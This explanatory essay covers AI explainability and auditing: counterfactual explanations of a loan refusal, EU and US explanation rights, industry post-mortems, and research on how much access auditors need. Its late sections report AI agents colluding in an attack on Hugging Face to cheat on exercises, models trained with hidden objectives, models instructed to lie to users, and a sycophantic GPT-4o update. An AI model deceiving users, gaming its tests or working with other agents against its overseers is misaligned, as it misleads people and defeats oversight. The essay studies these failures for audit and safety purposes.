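The free experts would resemble welfare caseworkers. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare decisions, people received notices denying them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have called a caseworker to find out which signature was missing. Vredenburgh accepts that even a good explanation is little use without a way to appeal.

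### The nearest version of her that gets the loan

The refused applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about the rule. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed a decision. They are meant to help people understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and people can use them without seeing the model's workings.

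A computer can find such a change by solving this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real details, x′ is an altered version of them, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version, and y′ is the score she needs, 20. The first part of the formula penalises altered versions that miss 20, and the weight λ sets the size of that penalty. The second part, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered version and her real details. In practice, the computer finds the best altered version for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the best version scores close enough to 20.

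The applicant needs 3 more points. She would get them with one fewer store card, 6 thousand more in income (0.5 × 6), or one and a half more years without a missed payment (2 × 1.5). The lender's measure of distance determines which of these is closest to her actual details.

Adding up the raw changes would make the total depend on the units, so Wachter and colleagues first divide each change by how much that detail typically varies between people. They measure this variation by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all people fall. Suppose this is 8 thousand for income, three years for payment records and one card for the number of store cards held.

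| Change | Distance with income in thousands | Distance with income in tens of thousands | Distance divided by typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store card fewer | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 6 thousand more income | 6 | **0.6** | 0.75 |
| One and a half more clean years | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.5** |

Each measure leads to a different change. The third is the most defensible because it doesn't depend on the units, but it would have the applicant wait 18 months when she could close a card this afternoon. The distance doesn't reflect how hard each change is unless someone builds that in.

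Squaring the changes before adding them would be worse. If they were squared, with income measured in thousands, the nearest successful applicant would earn about 113 more, have five more clean months and hold two-thirds of a store card fewer. Adding the changes without squaring them tends to produce explanations that are easier to act on because they change only one or two details.

### Choosing which change to report

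All three explanations are true, but the applicant would respond to each differently. If the lender mentions the store cards, she can close one and reapply, though she might reopen it later. If it mentions income, she might look for extra work or give up. If it mentions her payment record, she will probably keep paying on time, as the lender wants, but go without the loan in the meantime.

The choice of explanation also affects whether she finds mistakes. Only the explanation about store cards gives her a reason to check how many cards the bureau has on file. If it has counted one she already closed, a letter about her income would lead her to look for a better-paid job when the problem is a clerical error.

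A lender that issues credit cards may also have its own interest in telling customers to earn more rather than to close a card. A selective explanation could even hide discrimination. Suppose the formula also took away 3 points for living in certain neighbourhoods. The lender could send everyone it refused an accurate letter saying how much more income they needed, without ever mentioning the neighbourhood.

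The lender could avoid most of this by reporting all three changes, along with the details it used. That is easy with three inputs but would be overwhelming with 300. Even with three, changes can be combined in endless ways, such as 2 thousand more in income and one more clean year. For a large model, someone has to choose which changes to report, and it would be safer not to leave that choice entirely to the lender.

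Counterfactuals also describe only the model. Vredenburgh would rather tell people the relevant rules and what generally causes the outcome the lender cares about, such as repaying a loan. That would give the applicant a reason to become a safer borrower, whereas a counterfactual may only show her how to look like one. But Vredenburgh's kind of explanation wouldn't show her how close she came to being approved, so the two kinds work better together.

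### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU law already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

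An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought CK had been told enough. She challenged their refusal in court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said she should get the data used about her, the formula and the value assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation. The company maintained it had trade secrets to protect.

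The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. However complex its system is, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

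The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though it doesn't settle which ones a company should report. For the loan formula, a letter listing the three changes would probably do more to satisfy the ruling than a copy of the formula.

Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or expose other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

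The lender therefore couldn't refuse to explain its decision just by calling its weights secret. It would have to show them to a judge, who might let it keep the exact weights from the applicant but require it to tell her about her cards. The judge could also check that the explanation was true. This is a small version of the confidential audit, with the advantage that the judge can order the lender to act.

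The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer had genuinely weighed the applicant's 17 against other evidence, the right might not apply. The law could also change, because in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft that would amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

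The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the system is on Annex III's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

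BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says these explanations should let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It probably matters most for decisions like the loan officer's, where human involvement might defeat a GDPR claim.

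It is not clear that anyone can use Article 86 yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the parts of the Act that lawmakers didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so the right formally exists now. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems have been postponed to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

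The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A literal reading would leave Article 86 with little to apply to before December 2027, and a lender that never changed its scoring system might avoid it for years afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For now, the refused applicant would be better off relying on the GDPR.

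### What American lenders have to say

Vredenburgh notes that US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, whether or not a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

The regulation's official commentary lets lenders choose how to select the reasons from a scoring system, and the choice can change the main reason an applicant is given. Lenders can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the bar, or with the average for all applicants. The refused applicant got 20 points for income, 6 for her payment record and −9 for her store cards. Suppose people at or just above the bar average 22, 4 and −5. Her biggest shortfall is then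 4 points on store cards. If all applicants average 27, 5 and −8, her biggest shortfall by the second method is 7 points on income.

The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice that lists "number of store cards" might be enough, although she couldn't learn from it that closing one would have got her the loan. The American rule is narrower than the European ones because it covers only credit, but it applies whether a machine or a person made the decision.

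### Proof that it works instead of reasons

Critics of a right to explanation argue that people often benefit more from a correct decision than from knowing the reasons for it. The philosopher Alex John London makes this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. London therefore wants systems to be carefully tested for accuracy and reliability in a particular use, and thinks that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

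Suppose one system finds 97% of tumours but can't explain its answers, while another can explain its answers but finds only 90%. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the first would miss 30 and the second 100. Most patients would surely choose the first. Explainable systems aren't always less accurate, but when they are, an explanation does little to make up for a missed tumour.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam add that the available explanations may not tell doctors what they need to know. A common method produces a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. They recommend thorough validation, including on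 patients from other hospitals, as a more direct way to show that a system works.

The argument extends beyond medicine. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the kind of explanation the moral arguments require, and would judge automated decisions by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

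### Tumours and loans

The argument for validation is strongest when everyone wants the same result and can find out later whether the system was right. A patient and her doctor both want an accurate reading of her scan, and a biopsy can confirm it. The patient also has little use for the reasons, since she can't change what the scan shows.

Lending is different because the lender wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants the money. The applicant also knows things the lender doesn't, such as that she has closed a card, and she can act to improve her score. A formula that is right about 97% of borrowers may still be wrong about her, and knowing its accuracy rate doesn't help her find an error to correct.

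Lending decisions are also harder to validate. The lender finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it wrongly refuses thousands of reliable borrowers, its repayment rate could still look excellent. An auditor could ask the lender to approve a random sample of low-scoring applicants, but the lender would have to accept the extra losses. Explanations let some refused applicants point out mistakes that don't show up in the repayment figures, though they don't solve the problem.

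Vredenburgh would also vary the requirement according to what is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, it shouldn't use a system so opaque that they have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. When it distributes benefits such as jobs, a more general explanation may be enough, provided everyone is equally able to use it. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden of the requirement, although people will disagree about which benefits are entitlements. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, and so would give the refused applicant an explanation without first requiring evidence of discrimination.

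The same patient may need both kinds of protection. When a system reads her scan, she should care mainly about how often it is right. If her insurer then uses another system to deny coverage for the treatment, she needs the reasons for the denial, because the insurer saves money by refusing and may have the wrong diagnosis on file.

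## Does visibility help developers find and fix faults?

Wrong information on file can also hurt the organisation that relies on it. A lender loses a customer when an error leads it to refuse someone who would have repaid, so it has its own reasons to look for mistakes.

Suppose the credit bureau used to send the lender only an applicant's open store cards, and the lender's software counted them. On 1 March the bureau began sending closed cards too, each marked "closed", but the software ignored the mark and counted every card. The refused applicant has two open store cards and one closed one, so the software recorded three and gave her 17 instead of 20.

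The log entry for her application lists the inputs as 40, 3 and 3. Those inputs do produce a score of 17, so the formula is working and one of the inputs must be wrong. The entry also gives the version of the data feed, so an engineer can find the data the bureau sent, which lists three cards, one of them closed. The change log shows that the feed changed on 1 March. The engineer can confirm the cause by scoring her file again without the closed card, which gives 20.

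The lender can also use the date in the change log to decide where to start looking for other affected applicants. Each closed card took 3 points off an applicant's score, so the fault can't have led to any wrongful approvals. A refusal was wrong if the applicant had one closed card and a recorded score of at least 17, or two closed cards and a score of at least 14. The lender can rescore everyone scored since 1 March in minutes if it logged their inputs and kept the bureau's data.

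But someone has to notice the fault first. If the lender usually refuses 600 people a month and the new feed adds 20 more, the total of 620 will look normal. The lender's repayment rate won't fall either, because it covers only the people who were approved. The applicant could spot the mistake if her refusal letter listed "three store cards", and her complaint could help the other 19.

### Who uses explanation tools

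Few models are as easy to check as the loan formula. For more complicated ones, developers can use tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. A popular method uses Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the gap between one person's score and the average score. Suppose the average applicant earns 45 thousand, has gone two years without a missed payment and holds two store cards, for a score of 20.5. The refused applicant scored 3.5 points lower. Compared with the average, her income lowered her score by 2.5 points and her store cards lowered it by 3, while her payment record raised it by 2.

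Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. In organisations that used explanations, the most common users were engineers checking what their own models had learned. Of eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

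The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, so some organisations wanted an expert to check them before users saw them. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea of what explanations should achieve. Most of those that had deployed explanations belonged to Partnership on AI, so they were probably more interested in transparency than the average company.

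Later studies partly agree. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one of 42 practitioners reported using explanations in a live product to make it more trustworthy. Others distrusted the tools because the explanations didn't always make sense. But *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) describes a shift from using explanations only for debugging towards also using them to win users' trust. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners *Position* (2026) surveyed about a recent project, 20 had wanted to increase trust, 18 to debug a model and only three to comply with regulations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) finds that companies increasingly tailor explanations to their audience.

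Companies may be trying harder to explain their models to users, but it's not clear that they succeed. In an experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), most developers wrote explanations that the intended readers, such as nurses and patients, could not have followed. Enforcing a policy on explanations made developers comply more often but did little to improve their explanations.

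### Tests with planted faults

Engineers' use of these tools doesn't prove that the tools find faults. Researchers can test this by building a fault into a model and seeing whether anyone detects it. They also do this in audit games, where teams search a language model for a hidden objective.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell birds from dogs, but put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned to rely on the background. When they showed it backgrounds with no animals, it gave the matching answer 97% of the time. Heat maps of the pictures highlighted the background, so they could reveal this fault.

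The heat maps were much worse at revealing wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, then compared the heat map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a model that had learned from the correct label. On a scale where identical images score 1, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer would struggle to tell them apart. Some methods also drew nearly the same map after the researchers had reset the top layers of a trained network to random values, which makes those methods no use for finding that fault.

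In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its answers were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, even though most participants noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

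These heat maps came from pictures that contained the misleading background. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut may not think to look at the right pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to judge children's bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital's tag to all the X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. Heat maps of tagged X-rays pointed to the tag, but those of untagged X-rays gave no reliable sign of the problem. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model was ignoring it, which could send an engineer looking for a nonexistent fault. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

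They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The table gives the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about possible shortcuts | Participants told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
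| Test of a named concept | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only one group rejected the model. People in that group knew about possible shortcuts and had a tool that tests whether a particular concept, such as a striped pattern, affects the answer. The tool can only test a concept that someone has named. Similarly, the lender's engineers could have found the fault immediately by comparing applicants with and without closed cards, but they had no reason to suspect closed cards until the applicant complained.

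These experiments covered only image models, and other researchers are more optimistic about the tools. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare them and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

### When experts misread the charts

Data scientists can also miss a fault that a tool displays clearly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them one of two popular explanation tools and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The data contained six problems like those data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average. Filling in missing values with the average is common, and the lender's analyst did something similar with missing incomes. The change made the model treat being 38 as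 a strong sign of a high income.

The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant decided the spike "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants found fewer than three of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

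In a follow-up survey of 197 people, the researchers showed some participants deliberately absurd charts, with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as likely as the others to consider it ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready. More experienced participants were less easily fooled.

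People read charts more accurately when the model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, as the very simple loan formula does, than when Shapley values explained a more complicated model. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, so in this case developers could have used the model that was easier to check without losing accuracy. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused explanation tools or trusted them too much.

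### A flattering update to GPT-4o

There is less controlled evidence on how developers trace faults in the language models people use every day. The main public sources are post-mortems, which companies write after something goes wrong, choosing which failures to cover and how much to reveal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Post-mortems still show what engineers relied on, which in the cases below was mostly version histories, training records and complaints. None of the accounts mentions heat maps or Shapley values.

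OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from feedback and early usage data that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

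OpenAI could roll back the update before it knew the cause because it still had a version that worked. It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes had each looked beneficial but had a bad effect together. One of them rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

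A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although neither signal had changed.

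The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. Poor visibility therefore only partly explains the failure, since the people making the decision knew about the testers' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good. It also admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed.

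### Three bugs at once

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began wrongly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August to how the company balanced traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to that programming tool sent to the wrong kind of server. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

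In late August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. At about the same time, an update exposed a bug in the software that selects each word. A fast method for finding the most likely next words sometimes dropped the most likely one. Engineers had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding this second bug. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on.

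Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a rare fault. If bad routing cut a test score by 20 points on 0.8% of requests, the average would fall by only 0.16 points. Users' complaints were confusing because three faults caused different symptoms on different systems, and Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

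Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read people's conversations, particularly if the user hasn't reported a problem, so they couldn't simply look up the bad answers. The lender faces a milder version of this conflict because it can trace a mistake with three numbers per applicant, while a developer of language models may need to read an entire private conversation. Anthropic asked users to send in more examples and promised debugging tools that would protect their privacy.

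### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Six months later, Claude Code users again complained for weeks before the company found the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes made in March and April 2026.

In one case, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the decision after users objected. In another, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The faulty code passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated experiment and a change in how the software displayed reasoning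 made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed that this instruction had reduced performance by 3%, and the company removed it. The lender's engineer used roughly the same method when rescoring the applicant's file without the closed card.

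| Fault or change | Introduced | Main fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of Claude Code's reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
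| Short-answer instruction in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The GPT-4o update affected everyone who used the new version, and OpenAI began to reverse it within four days. The routing fault, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred, lasted a month. The lower reasoning setting lasted longest, but Anthropic had no bug to trace. It knew what it had changed and needed to be persuaded that users disliked it.

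In both of its post-mortems, Anthropic credits users with helping it isolate the faults. It also tested whether its own models could have caught the reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how often the newer model would catch other bugs or raise false alarms.

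### Tracing goblins through training data

A habit that a model learns in training is harder to remove than a software change, which engineers can undo by restoring the old code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits, and they found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

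Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without that personality. This suggested that the habit came from the training for that personality.

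OpenAI next compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from that personality to other settings. One likely cause was the reuse of some of the model's own answers as training examples. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

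This search depended on records that no outsider had: usage broken down by personality, the reward for each answer and the training examples. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared. The company removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it mentioned goblins too, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

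## How much must outside evaluators see, and who decides what they publish?

An outside evaluator who could only send questions to GPT-5.5 might have noticed its goblins but couldn't have traced them to the training rewards.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. Auditors who can see a model's inner workings can attack it more effectively and study how it reaches its answers. If they also have the training data, internal documents and the company's own test results, they can work out where to look for problems. Companies resist because they fear for their trade secrets and their customers' privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note that even black-box access carries some of this risk.

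In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. Only one team had restricted access, so luck or skill might explain part of the difference. It is also hard to tell whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the other three teams had both.

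### Trading access for queries

If a regulator could have either the lender's formula or the outcomes of another 10,000 applications, the better choice would depend on what it wanted to find out. Goyal and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off by simulating audits that varied in access to the model's workings, number of queries, and the auditor's computing power.

In each simulation, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers give it a fixed amount of access, queries and computing power, train it on cases where they know the right answer, then test it on new cases. They repeat this for every combination of the three resources and record the best result for each as P(access, queries, computing power). Combinations with the same P are interchangeable for that audit. If 1,000 queries without access did as well as 100 with it, a company could offer an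 auditor 900 more queries instead of opening up its model.

At the lowest level of access, the probe is given only the model's final answer. Next it is given the raw score behind that answer, and then the hidden layers (the network's intermediate calculations) one at a time, from the output back towards the input. For the refused applicant, the final answer is "refused" and the raw score is 17. The closest thing the loan formula has to a hidden layer is the breakdown of her score into 20, 6 and −9.

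### Measuring a fairness gap

The first audit task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then used probes to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was reasonably large. More computing power cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3.

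Access mattered little because the gap is in the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants under 60 and 50% of older ones. An auditor who checks 50 random applicants from each group will typically misestimate this 10-point gap by about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. The formula alone wouldn't reveal the gap, because the gap also depends on applicants' incomes, payment records and store cards.

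### Catching a manipulated answer

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to identify the false answers. Goyal and colleagues made these hard to spot. For each query, they looked for the most similar input that got the opposite answer and was about as far as the query from the boundary between the two answers.

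The lender could cheat an auditor in the same way. The auditor submits the refused applicant's details, which score 17, below the bar of 20. The lender secretly runs the formula on someone with the same income and payment record but only one store card. That person scores 23, so the lender reports "approved".

An auditor who sees only "approved" has no reason to doubt it, and a score of 23 isn't obviously wrong either. But if the lender also showed the breakdown of 20, 6 and −3, an auditor who had seen a few honest breakdowns would notice that three store cards should have subtracted 9 points, not 3.

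The probes' results are consistent with this. Goyal and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped mainly when the probe had access to the inside of the model, and only up to about 100 per model.

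The experiment assumes that the developer fakes the input but not the internal calculations. A developer willing to fake the input might also try to fake the calculations, though it would have to invent many numbers that are consistent with each other. The auditor would then need a better probe and many more examples to detect the deception.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some of their instructions were to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement.

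Access mattered here too, but most of the benefit came from one hidden layer. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and no further layer added more than 0.01. Probes with one hidden layer and 100 conversations averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they averaged with no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations. With both the layer and the 3,000 conversations, they reached 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone.

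| Audit task | More access | More queries | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error fell by 1 to 3 points | Error fell by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Error fell by 2 to 10 points |
| Manipulated answers | AUROC rose by about 0.19 in total, from 0.5 | Helped up to about 100 per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | AUROC rose by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then barely at all | AUROC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rose by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

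The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on lies such as a model denying it knew an answer after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. On another kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Giving the probes more of the model's internals made them slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned to detect a model following an instruction to lie. This is a problem for advocates of deep access, because auditors worry most about lies nobody asked for and are unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of them.

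Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and a better audit method might get more from the same resources. Even so, a regulator checking the lender for age discrimination should ask for thousands of decisions before it presses for the formula. If the regulator suspects the lender is faking the decisions it reports, it needs to see how the lender calculated them.

### Six days at OpenAI

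In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises made contact with one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat on the exercises. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, though Goyal and colleagues note that the incident hadn't triggered any mandatory reporting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings.

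Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed. The exercises had contributed, because their designers estimated that about 30 to 40% were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

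The day before it reached the agreement, METR had set out what a thorough inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the proposal, so readers can compare it with the agreement.

| What METR said a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |
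| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| An inquiry into how training led to the behaviour | Excluded by the agreement |

The investigators' access doesn't fit neatly into the AI Assurance Levels. They read raw reasoning and questioned staff, as auditors would at the second level, but had less time than is usual at the first.

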